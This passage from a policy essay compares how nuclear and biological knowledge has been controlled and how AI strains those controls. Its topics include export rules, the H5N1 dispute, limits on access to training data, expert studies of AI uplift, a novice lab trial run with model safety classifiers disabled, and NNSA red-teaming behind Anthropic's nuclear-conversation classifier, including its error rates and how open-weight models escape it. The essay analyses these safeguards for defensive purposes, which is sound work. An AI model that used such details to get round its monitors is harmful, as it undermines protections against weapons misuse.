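A dedicated entry would give companies a clearer answer. If one government treats a model's parameters as technical data and another does not, a company could move its work to the more lenient country. A common entry would prevent that, at least among members that implemented it. It would also alert nuclear companies that have not considered what their AI contractors might take with them.

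An entry for AI models would be hard to write because the Nuclear Suppliers Group tries to limit its dual-use list to items that are "significant" and "controllable". An open-weight model is not controllable once people have downloaded it, and a computing threshold would be a poor test of nuclear significance. An entry restricted to models trained on controlled nuclear information would make more sense, but the existing definition of technology already covers those models if users can recover the information.

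Governments would therefore do better to agree on how to read the existing definitions. The Group could state that parameters count as technical data when someone could extract controlled information from them, and that a company is responsible for what its agents export. It could add this to its paper on intangible transfers, which it has just revised. This would still need general agreement, but governments would accept it more easily than a new item on the lists. Governments that do not want to wait can publish the same interpretation for their own exporters, because the guidelines leave licensing to national authorities and allow them to control additional items.

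A common interpretation would not deal with public models, or with an unpublished answer that a model assembles from public facts for an anonymous user. Export licensing is poorly suited to either case because it depends on an exporter who knows what they are sending and to whom. Export licensing can still keep unpublished enrichment data out of models that leave the country. Companies can apply that rule now by protecting a trained model as they would the drawings it was trained on.

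## Why did biology not develop comparable controls on knowledge?

Biologists published openly long before any government saw their work as a weapons problem, and no disaster has since forced them to stop. Their field also lacks the bottleneck that made nuclear controls workable, because pathogens, unlike enriched uranium, can reproduce. Governments kept their own biological weapons programs secret, but none claimed control over the whole field as the United States did over nuclear weapons information in 1946. When an open laboratory produced a dangerous result, the people in charge usually decided to publish it.

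### Two fields compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A secret US Army project from 1942 | Medicine and farming; the anthrax strain in the 2001 letter attacks in the United States came from a dead cow in Texas |
| Material | Uranium or plutonium that a state has to enrich or breed | Organisms that reproduce; a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes can have a billion descendants in ten hours |
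| Sites | Fewer than 20 countries enrich uranium | In the United States alone, more than 200 organizations are registered to hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins |
| Information | US law makes weapons information secret from the moment it exists | In 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed to publish DNA sequences within 24 hours |
| Verification | IAEA inspectors check what states declare | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors; the Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its weapons program |

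The difference in material explains much of the rest. An inspector can weigh uranium and notice that five kilograms are missing, but weighing a stock of bacteria would show little, because a thief needs only a trace and can grow more. Equipment is also weak evidence of a weapons program because, as *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025) points out, much of what a biological weapons program needs is also used in medical research, public health and agriculture. An inspectorate modeled on the IAEA would have to visit vaccine plants, breweries and university departments, and would usually find nothing conclusive.

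Nuclear science and biology differ less in secrecy than the table suggests. The United States ran a classified biological weapons program from 1943 to 1969, and it declassified a great deal of information about reactors in the 1950s. The biggest difference is that the law treats a new nuclear weapons result as secret even before any official has reviewed it, but leaves a new biological result unrestricted.

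### Asilomar and the 1985 directive

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different species. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under containment that matched its risk. They worried about accidents, and the organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. The agreement limited how scientists did experiments but not what they published.

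The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the world's biomedical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. These apply only to institutions that accept NIH money (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, 2026). The guidelines have lasted, with revisions, for nearly 50 years. NIH proposed a replacement in August 2026 (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

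The next decision came during the Cold War, when officials in Washington feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology from universities. A 1982 study for the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Dale Corson, found that open scientific communication contributed little to the loss of technology. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, such results should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the agency has to classify the work, and it should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant.

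Scientists had fought for this policy, and the Physics Today editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called it a milestone. The Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

NSDD-189 makes an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The Atomic Energy Act is such a statute, so the directive did not affect Restricted Data. Biology had no equivalent law, so officials could only classify a project or leave it unrestricted. The directive also works badly for unexpected results, because officials cannot classify them in advance.

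### Mousepox and the 1918 virus

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally made mousepox, which is related to smallpox but does not infect people, deadly even to vaccinated mice. They debated whether to publish the work, then published it in full. No rule required anyone to review the paper for security.

After the anthrax letters killed five people in autumn 2001, a US National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink studied how to prevent the misuse of biological research. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as making a vaccine ineffective. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing themselves, through existing university biosafety committees and voluntary decisions by journals. It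 also proposed a national advisory board, and in 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which had no power to stop a paper from being published.

The board faced its first real test in 2005, after American government scientists and their colleagues reconstructed the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. It unanimously supported publication, reasoning that the work could help others prepare for the next pandemic. Two years later the board proposed a general framework for overseeing such research. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that successive administrations had still not officially responded to the proposal by late 2011.

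### The H5N1 dispute

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result. Both had American government funding. By then H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, nearly all of whom had caught it from birds.

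In December NSABB advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the two papers without crucial details. Authorized researchers would get the full versions, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented in scientific research. The request was new for biology, but in 1940 American physicists had set up a committee to delay papers on fission.

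Flu researchers paused their experiments for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year. In March 2012, after the scientists supplied more information, NSABB reversed itself and supported full publication. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's.

Many Dutch government officials wanted to block the paper but had no law that let them, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They turned to the EU's export controls, which cover dangerous flu viruses and related technical data, and told Fouchier that he needed a license to send the manuscript to an American journal. He refused to apply at first, but he could have faced up to six years in prison, so he applied under protest. He received the license on 27 April 2012 and published in June.

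Erasmus then sued, citing exemptions for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain, both of which also appear in the nuclear suppliers' guidelines. A Dutch court ruled for the government in September 2013. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the judges held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research. They also said that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was exempt. In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled this ruling on procedural grounds, because Erasmus had already received its license and had nothing to gain from the case. The courts therefore never settled whether a government may demand an export license for a scientific paper, though researchers in the Netherlands have generally assumed that it may.

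The license was a poor tool even for a government that wanted control. Publishing in a Dutch journal might not have required one, although readers abroad could have read it within minutes. Fouchier also pointed out that H7N9, another bird flu virus he planned to study, was not on the EU list.

### Why openness kept winning

These disputes mostly arose after the work was finished. By then other people knew the results, and the scientists needed publications for their careers. Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference. The physicists of 1940 accepted delays in publication only because of the war, and biologists faced no such pressure.

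Biology's reviewers also had little power and close ties to the people they reviewed. NSABB could only advise, and NIH was the main sponsor of the research while also housing its oversight. Bloomfield and colleagues think such arrangements give too much authority to parties who are not objective about the risks. A compromise such as redacting the H5N1 papers required a lawful way to decide who could read the withheld details, and no such system existed. Reviewers were left to choose between full publication and suppression, and most preferred publication.

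### Good judgment or luck?

Defense against disease depends on scientists being able to use results from strangers. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine on 16 March. No country could have started a vaccine trial that quickly if each laboratory had needed clearance to read about coronaviruses. Publication is also one of the few ways a country can show other governments that its research on dangerous pathogens is defensive, because the Biological Weapons Convention provides no inspectors. Nuclear secrecy did much less harm, since few people outside weapons programs need a weapon design.

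One argument is that biology was lucky, because few people have tried to exploit its openness. The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, who would have needed no published paper. In 1984 a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill by putting salmonella in salad bars, but killed nobody. Very few groups have wanted to cause an epidemic, perhaps because they could not control it. A good record against so few attempts does not show that publication was safe, and nobody can withdraw the papers if more capable attackers appear.

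Openness was clearly right for ordinary research on infectious disease, where the benefits are large and easy to identify, but it is much harder to justify for the few disputed papers. Supporters of the H5N1 studies said the results would help detect dangerous strains in birds, but detecting them did not require publishing every detail of the method. Two years after the papers appeared, Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, found there was still no consensus on how to oversee such work.

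### Skill as a barrier

How lucky biology was depends partly on how much someone without experience can do with a published paper. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), compares the large American and Soviet programs with smaller efforts in Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Living organisms vary and behave unpredictably, so written procedures often fail when new people try them. A new Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan took several years to get production working, even though it had written procedures and experienced staff from an older site. Aum had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also finds that secrecy damages weapons programs because it separates people who need to learn from each other. This agrees with Hymans's finding that bad management ruined many nuclear programs.

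Kathleen Vogel reached a similar view by studying laboratories. Her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) examines how American researchers synthesized poliovirus in 2002, which many commentators took as proof that anyone could now make a virus from published information. She found that the work depended on skills that laboratory members taught each other in person and that outsiders struggled to reproduce. Vogel criticizes intelligence agencies for counting equipment and publications while paying too little attention to people. Her examples include American claims in 2003 about mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq, which turned out not to exist.

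Both authors make a good case that information alone was not enough. But their evidence is mostly about older methods, and the state programs they describe were meant to produce large quantities of an agent ready for military use, which is harder than what a terrorist might attempt. Commercial kits and services have since replaced some of the skill those methods required. At a roundtable in June 2025, some experts thought that AI models were lowering the barrier by helping with planning and troubleshooting, while others stressed that a lack of tacit knowledge still holds people back. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports the discussion and warns against assuming that today's bottlenecks will last. Researchers have begun to study the question in experiments with novices.

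If this barrier weakens, biology is more exposed than the nuclear field, because someone who acquires a nuclear designer's skill still has to obtain plutonium, while a skilled biologist needs no material that is comparably scarce.

### Lists, DNA orders and funding bans

The United States has one strict control, a list of "select agents". Laboratories that hold these pathogens and toxins must register, and their staff must pass background checks. Legis1 (2026), citing the Congressional Research Service, reports that no other single federal law enforces biosafety and biosecurity. The select agent rules govern possession and do not restrict what people write about the agents.

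DNA synthesis screening is the closest thing biology has to export control. Companies make DNA to order, and careful ones check whether the requested sequence matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer is legitimate. The US government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it required scientists with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump's order of 5 May 2025 on biological research told officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days. More than 400 days later it was still unclear whether they had done so, as Senator Jon Ossoff complained in a letter to the White House (Ossoff (2026)). In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate (2026)), which would have the Commerce Department regulate the security of DNA synthesis.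 AI may also design harmful sequences that screening misses because they do not resemble anything on a list of known dangers.

The same presidential order suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* made the ban permanent on 20 July 2026. It prohibits funding for research that is likely to have one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, defeating a vaccine and recreating an extinct pathogen, so the government would no longer pay for the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. It probably wouldn't fund the H5N1 experiments either. Under a March 2012 policy, a very similar list had triggered only extra review.

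The White House issued that earlier policy on 29 March 2012, in the middle of the H5N1 dispute (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The 2026 version goes further in other ways. A single independent board reviews borderline proposals, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the ban does not cover privately funded research at institutions that receive no federal money. Purely computational work is also generally allowed, even if it designs new biological agents, though the policy applies once someone proposes to create one. Research institutions are instructed not to release information that would compromise national security, and the safeguards for borderline projects include warning journals before submitting a paper. For journals, extra review is only a suggestion.

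Scientists disagree about whether the ban is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, said the ban would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Some supporters of tighter rules also fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Their worry is reasonable, because researchers have to judge for themselves whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood" and could lose their funding if they judge wrongly.

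### Restricting the data that train models

Some biologists now want to control certain data before AI developers can use them. More than 100 researchers endorsed the idea after a 2025 conference marking the 50th anniversary of Asilomar. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The next covers general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the highest covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. Users would need to prove their identity at the middle levels and get approval for each use at the upper ones. For the most sensitive data, they would send their code to a secure computer and receive only results that had been checked.

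The proposal rests on early evidence that models without such data are worse at the corresponding tasks. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out many viral sequences, and both models then did poorly on tests involving the missing viruses. When other researchers trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect people, its predictions about those viruses improved. This result supports the idea that data matter, but also shows that leaving data out of a model gives limited protection while the same data are public. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only newly created data, so data that are already public would remain available.

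The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that nobody can identify in advance which data points give a model a dangerous ability, so developers would have to exclude large amounts of useful data. It recommends that the government treat high-quality public data as a strategic asset and produce more. Bloomfield and colleagues concede part of this, since some models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels are meant to protect. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) takes a third approach, leaving the data unrestricted and controlling who can use the riskiest tools.

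*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the data levels would have worked in early 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would have freed data on the new virus, but vaccine designers also relied on earlier published work on related coronaviruses. If some of that work had been restricted, fewer people would have known it when the outbreak began.

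Like Restricted Data, the data levels would classify information by subject as soon as someone produces it, and they would apply to private companies as well as government grantees. Otherwise they are much milder. Any qualified researcher could apply for access, officials would have to answer by a deadline, and an independent body would hear appeals. A new Pathogen Data Board would write and regularly revise the rules. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the system to the handling of health records, which is a closer match than nuclear secrecy.

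The best argument for the proposal comes from nuclear history, where controls worked better on expensive production than on ideas. Measuring how thousands of changes affect a virus takes a laboratory, skilled staff and money, so relatively few groups can produce such data, and a government can reach them before they publish. But unlike plutonium, data can be copied, and a single country that published them would undo the restriction for everyone. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

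## How far does AI strain the control of nuclear knowledge?

AI strains the control of nuclear knowledge most when a state with good engineers but no bomb wants to build one in secret. It could help such a state solve technical problems with fewer people, and perhaps with less risk of discovery. A terrorist group gains much less, because a better explanation of nuclear physics does not help it obtain plutonium. AI could still help it plan a theft or an act of sabotage. These judgments rest mostly on expert opinion and one abstract model. Nobody has publicly measured how much AI helps with nuclear weapons work, partly because secrecy law makes this difficult.

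### Three kinds of user

In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) asked experts where AI would help across the stages of a weapons program. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the year-long study, which included interviews, a workshop and a survey. Between 20 and 42 people, most of them from the United States and allied countries, answered each core nuclear question. They broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser".

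The table applies their findings and the history of earlier programs to three users. The first column covers a state that already has weapons or a large enrichment industry.

| Obstacle | State with a program | State starting in secret | Non-state group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Little help; it has its own records | Useful help with public literature, but not with well-kept secrets | Useful help, though the basic physics was public already |
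| Engineering skill | Faster simulation, manufacturing and maintenance | Probably the largest gain, if its engineers can judge the answers | Small gain; AI cannot practice for them |
| Procurement | Some savings | Possible help with finding suppliers and making parts at home | Little help; nobody openly sells fissile material |
| Concealment | Matters little to a state that is openly armed | Possibly smaller teams and sites, but inspectors can use AI too | Little to hide before it has material |
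| Access to material | Already solved | Still has to build and run a plant | Still has to steal it |

Bajema and Zarka's experts expected states with strong technical skills to gain the most from AI, but they saw limited use for it in advanced nuclear states, which finished optimizing their designs long ago. Both findings can hold if the main beneficiary is a country that has capable engineers and some civil nuclear industry but has never worked on weapons. An established nuclear power already has the knowledge that the controls are meant to deny to others. Its main new problem may be theft, because digitizing more of its design work gives an intruder more to copy.

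Several of the experts observed that people who need AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't use the answers. This is a good argument about terrorists and weak states, but it doesn't apply to a trained engineer who is stuck on a single problem.

Bajema and Zarka also named developments that would change their assessment, including AI that controls capable robots and AI that advances science by itself. AI has started to advance science by itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) cites research in which models produced new proofs and reaction mechanisms, and models have improved greatly since.

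### A trial with novices

The best experimental evidence on whether AI can replace hands-on skill comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

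AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). But with so few successes, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. However, the models frequently gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

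The trial supports the view that tacit knowledge was still a serious barrier for novices in mid-2025. It is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026. It is also weak evidence about governments, the most important users in the nuclear case, because they would employ teams of trained engineers and give them years. The volunteers also received their equipment and materials free, so a nuclear version of the trial would have to supply enriched uranium, which is usually what a would-be bomb maker lacks.

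The closest nuclear equivalent is still the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, which tested only whether physicists could design a weapon on paper.

### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog study whether a state could keep a weapons program secret if AI improves faster than the methods for detecting one. Their model has four parts:

- The enabling index, P, stands for everything that helps a state build a weapon unseen, such as AI, 3D printing and simulation software. It starts at 20 and follows an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120, which represents the limits set by material and physics. The formula is P = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)), where t is the time in years and g is the growth rate.
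- The detection index, D, starts at 50. It rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis, as it did after the discovery of Iraq's program in 1991.
- The gap between them, P − D, determines the probability that somebody discovers a secret program, which is 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4(P − D))). It is 55 percent when the indexes are equal and never falls below 10 percent.
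- States start secret programs at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. This assumes that each of about ten technically advanced states has a 0.5 percent chance of starting one in any year.

The expected number of undetected attempts, R, is the rate of attempts times the chance of escaping detection, summed over ten years. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

In the slowest of three scenarios, the enabling index initially doubles about every three years (g = 0.23). After six years it is at 53 and detection is at 55. The index overtakes detection after 6.3 years, and by year ten it is at 80 and detection is at 59. R comes to 0.17, which means a 16 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt. Allison and Herzog then add a "moonshot", a large investment that raises detection to 82 by year six and lowers the chance to 0.3 percent.

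| Initial doubling time of P | P overtakes D after | Ten-year chance | With the moonshot | If states also grow bolder | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6.3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The "bolder" columns assume that attempts rise to as much as four times the starting rate once the enabling index is far ahead, because more governments expect to get away with it. The highest figure, 76 percent, therefore depends on guesses about both politics and technology.

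The model's formula works almost like a switch. Discovery is 98 percent likely when the enabling index is ten points behind and 12 percent likely when it is ten points ahead, so risk is close to zero until the indexes cross. Each later year adds about 0.045 to R (0.05 attempts times a 90 percent chance of escaping discovery). In the fastest scenario, 8.9 years at 0.045 gives 0.40, the published figure.

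The results therefore depend almost entirely on the crossing date, which is calculated from numbers nobody has measured. The starting values are judgments, and starting detection at 56 instead of 50 would cut the 16 percent in the slowest case to about 10 percent. Allison and Herzog borrowed the growth rates from other fields, including 3D printing and computer chips, and took the seven-month doubling from the pace at which some AI capabilities were improving. Gains in skills such as writing software do not make an enrichment plant easier to hide at the same rate.

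Whether the moonshot succeeds also depends on how many years the calculation covers. In the slowest scenario, the enabling index would pass the improved detection index after 10.3 years, four months after the ten-year period ends. Over 15 years, without further upgrades, the chance of an undetected attempt would be nearly one in five.

An undetected attempt may still fail to produce a bomb. The formula has no term for technical failure, although only three of the ten post-1970 programs that Hymans counted had succeeded by the time of his study.

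Allison and Herzog call their index "not intended as a predictive tool", so its percentages are not forecasts. Its more useful result is that early investment in detection helps a great deal if AI improves at a moderate pace but very little if it improves extremely fast. In the fast case, Allison and Herzog would put more effort into controlling the technology itself and reducing the reasons states want a bomb.

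### Does scarce material keep the risk bounded?

The argument that scarce material is the main barrier to building a nuclear weapon is strongest for terrorist groups. Even if AI explained every public document on nuclear weapons to such a group, it would still lack the nuclear material to build one. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, a research update from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, contrasts the nuclear field with biology and cybersecurity for this reason. Physical barriers and established security rules already reduce much of the risk.

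The argument partly holds for states too. If Kemp is right that nearly any state could already build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, then a lack of knowledge is not what stops them, and AI can make little difference by supplying it. If Hymans is right that bad management ruins weapons programs, AI may not prevent that, because a dictator who punishes engineers for reporting problems can also ignore problems found with AI. Bajema and Zarka add that AI specialists and nuclear engineers rarely work in the same teams, and that none of this matters unless a government wants a bomb.

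But a state can make its own fissile material, and the obstacles are largely engineering, procurement and concealment. The best reason to worry about states using AI is that it could make these tasks easier, and so make the material less scarce.

Several of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed had this concern. They thought AI could steer a research team away from dead ends, make some tacit knowledge easier to acquire, and, together with advanced manufacturing, help a state enrich uranium in secret. The plant would not need to be large, because fueling one big power reactor for a year takes many times as much enrichment work as making the material for a single weapon. The same experts also stressed that creating and maintaining a weapons program is difficult.

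AI can become more useful to a nuclear weapons program without anyone designing it for that purpose. Allison and Herzog point out that companies improve their general models at mathematics, programming and science because customers pay for those skills, which are also useful in weapons work. A state that can rely on AI may also need fewer scientists and foreign suppliers. Intelligence services would then lose some of their best sources of warning, since a state that solved its problems at home would have no network like Khan's for them to watch.

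Montgomery, a political scientist whom Allison and Herzog cite, doubts that states could easily absorb AI into a nuclear program, since many struggled with earlier technologies. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is so widely used that most states already have people who are good at it, and they compare these people to the hobby drone racers who helped build Ukraine's drone forces. The comparison is weak because the racers already knew how to fly drones, while people who use AI at an office have not learned to run an enrichment plant.

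On the available evidence, the scarcity of nuclear material still limits the risk from terrorist groups, but it gives much less assurance about a capable state. Such a state would still have to obtain uranium, build a plant and run it for months or years, while other governments looked for the plant with better satellites and software. No public evidence shows that any state has used AI to shorten the route to a bomb.

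### Planning a theft or sabotage

A group that cannot make fissile material might use AI to plan how to steal it or how to attack a nuclear plant. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum funded workshops on this risk and ran them with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Case Lackner and Kara describe two online meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts, in July and October, and separate consultations. The organizers concentrated on theft of the most sensitive material and on sabotage that could cause a large release of radiation. They left out weapon design, which would have required classified information.

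The participants divided an attack into three stages, which were choosing a target, planning the attack and carrying it out. They generally agreed that AI would help mainly with the first two, because it can quickly combine large amounts of scattered public information. AI would be more likely to lead attackers to a weaker target than to give them a new method of attack. At the highest-risk sites, someone would probably still have to get inside. AI-enabled cyberattacks could support a physical attack, but the guards would still be there.

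This finding complicates regulators' decisions about how much to publish. Civil nuclear authorities publish a lot about the plants they license so that citizens can check the plants' safety. That was less risky when a reader had to request each document and study it by hand. But if regulators now withhold too much, the public will find it harder to notice a badly run plant.

Case Lackner and Kara conclude that most of the responsibility will fall on the nuclear security community. Their reasoning is sound, though readers might be suspicious because AI companies paid for the workshops. A developer cannot know the weak points of every nuclear site, and users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A plant that assumes its attackers have read and understood every public document is protected whichever model they use.

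The workshops are much less informative about states. A government that builds its own enrichment plant does not have to break into anyone else's.

### What AI developers do

Developers' safety frameworks, which set out when a more dangerous model needs stronger safeguards, give nuclear risk less attention than biological risk. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set formal thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities but listed nuclear and radiological ones only as a subject for further research. Anthropic's rules covered both biological and nuclear weapons. But in its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described tests for biological risk at length, while saying that it left tests for nuclear risk to the US government and did not publish the results. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, note that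 several leading companies had recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons, but mention no similar step for nuclear weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum gives two reasons for treating the fields differently. Much of the nuclear danger depends on getting past security at a particular site, so it is hard to identify knowledge that is harmful by itself. The information that would help developers test for the danger is also often classified. The Forum suggests that strengthening nuclear sites may deserve more effort than testing AI models. That priority makes sense for terrorism, but a framework written only with terrorists in mind would overlook a state that uses a commercial model to solve enrichment problems.

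Anthropic has gone further with a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations much as an email filter looks for spam. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic explains how they did it:

1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, trying to make them give dangerous answers.
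2. NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, and kept secrets out of the list so that Anthropic's staff could use it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and wrote artificial test questions, some harmful and some harmless. This avoided showing users' conversations to the government.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled the questions correctly, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the test.

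The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2 percent of the questions correctly. The test used more than 300 questions, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*.

These results are good, but the sample was small and unusual. The three percentages are consistent with one another only if nearly three quarters of the questions were harmful, whereas almost all ordinary conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. The test of 300 questions therefore included roughly 80 harmless ones. Zero mistakes on 80 questions is statistically compatible with a true error rate of nearly 4 percent, or hundreds of false alarms in every 10,000 harmless conversations.

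The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic began using it on part of its traffic. It flagged discussions of news from the Middle East, which a second system identified as harmless after reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught dangerous questions from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

The figures measure how well the classifier recognizes a suspicious question, but not whether Claude could have given a useful answer. The classifier also protects only models that run on a company's own servers, because someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier.

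### Testing for secrets

Outside researchers have unusual difficulty testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, because they need the correct answers to grade its responses and those answers are classified. A physicist without a security clearance can check the public science but cannot lawfully obtain the rest. If the model produces a real secret, the researcher may be holding Restricted Data and cannot publish the finding.

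Government specialists can grade a model's answers, but they cannot freely tell the AI company which are correct, because confirming an answer turns the model's guess into a reliable fact. Officials had the same worry about Hans Bethe's article in 1950. NNSA's list of warning signs avoids this problem by describing suspicious conversations without revealing which answers would work.

This kind of testing is recent. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and that Anthropic believed no leading model had been used in a top secret environment before. That October, President Biden gave the Energy Department 120 days to start developing the ability to test models quickly for nuclear risks, including with Restricted Data. The arrangement is sensible, but the public has to trust results it cannot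 see, whereas in biology Hong and colleagues could publish their methods and numbers for others to criticize.

A model might also produce Restricted Data without access to classified information, because the category covers nuclear weapons information no matter who creates it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, compare such a model to Howard Morland, who wrote the *Progressive* article on the hydrogen bomb. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas nobody had published together, and a model could combine public facts in the same way.

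Zhang and Henderson distinguish models that a company keeps on its own servers from models that anyone can download. If the company hosts the model and can filter its output, only a particular answer might be Restricted Data. If anyone can download the model and extract the information, the parameters themselves might be secret from the moment training put the information there, and the developer could break the law by releasing them. Whether export controls cover the model is a separate question.

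Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" that a court would hold a developer liable for an answer of this kind. That seems too confident, because the *Progressive* case never produced a final ruling and a criminal conviction would still require proof of what the developer intended or had reason to believe. They also suggest that a company's own warnings about nuclear risk could count against it. If courts accepted that, companies would have a reason to stop looking for the danger or talking about it.

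Zhang and Henderson's main recommendation is better. They want the federal government to tell developers when a model needs a nuclear review and how to get one, starting with open-weight models and AI systems that can do research on their own. A large company can call NNSA, but a small one may not know that it should. Clear rules would also help state legislatures, since the Atomic Energy Act may override state laws on nuclear information. Zhang and Henderson also ask whether restricting information is still the right tool if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct secrets. Against terrorist groups, protecting nuclear material probably matters more than restricting information, as it always has.

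### The Asilomar principles

Few people understand both AI and nuclear weapons well, so several groups are trying to bring the two professions together. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies held a conference at Asilomar, the site of the biologists' 1975 meeting. The more than 100 participants included people from AI companies, US national laboratories and foreign ministries, according to the center's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026).

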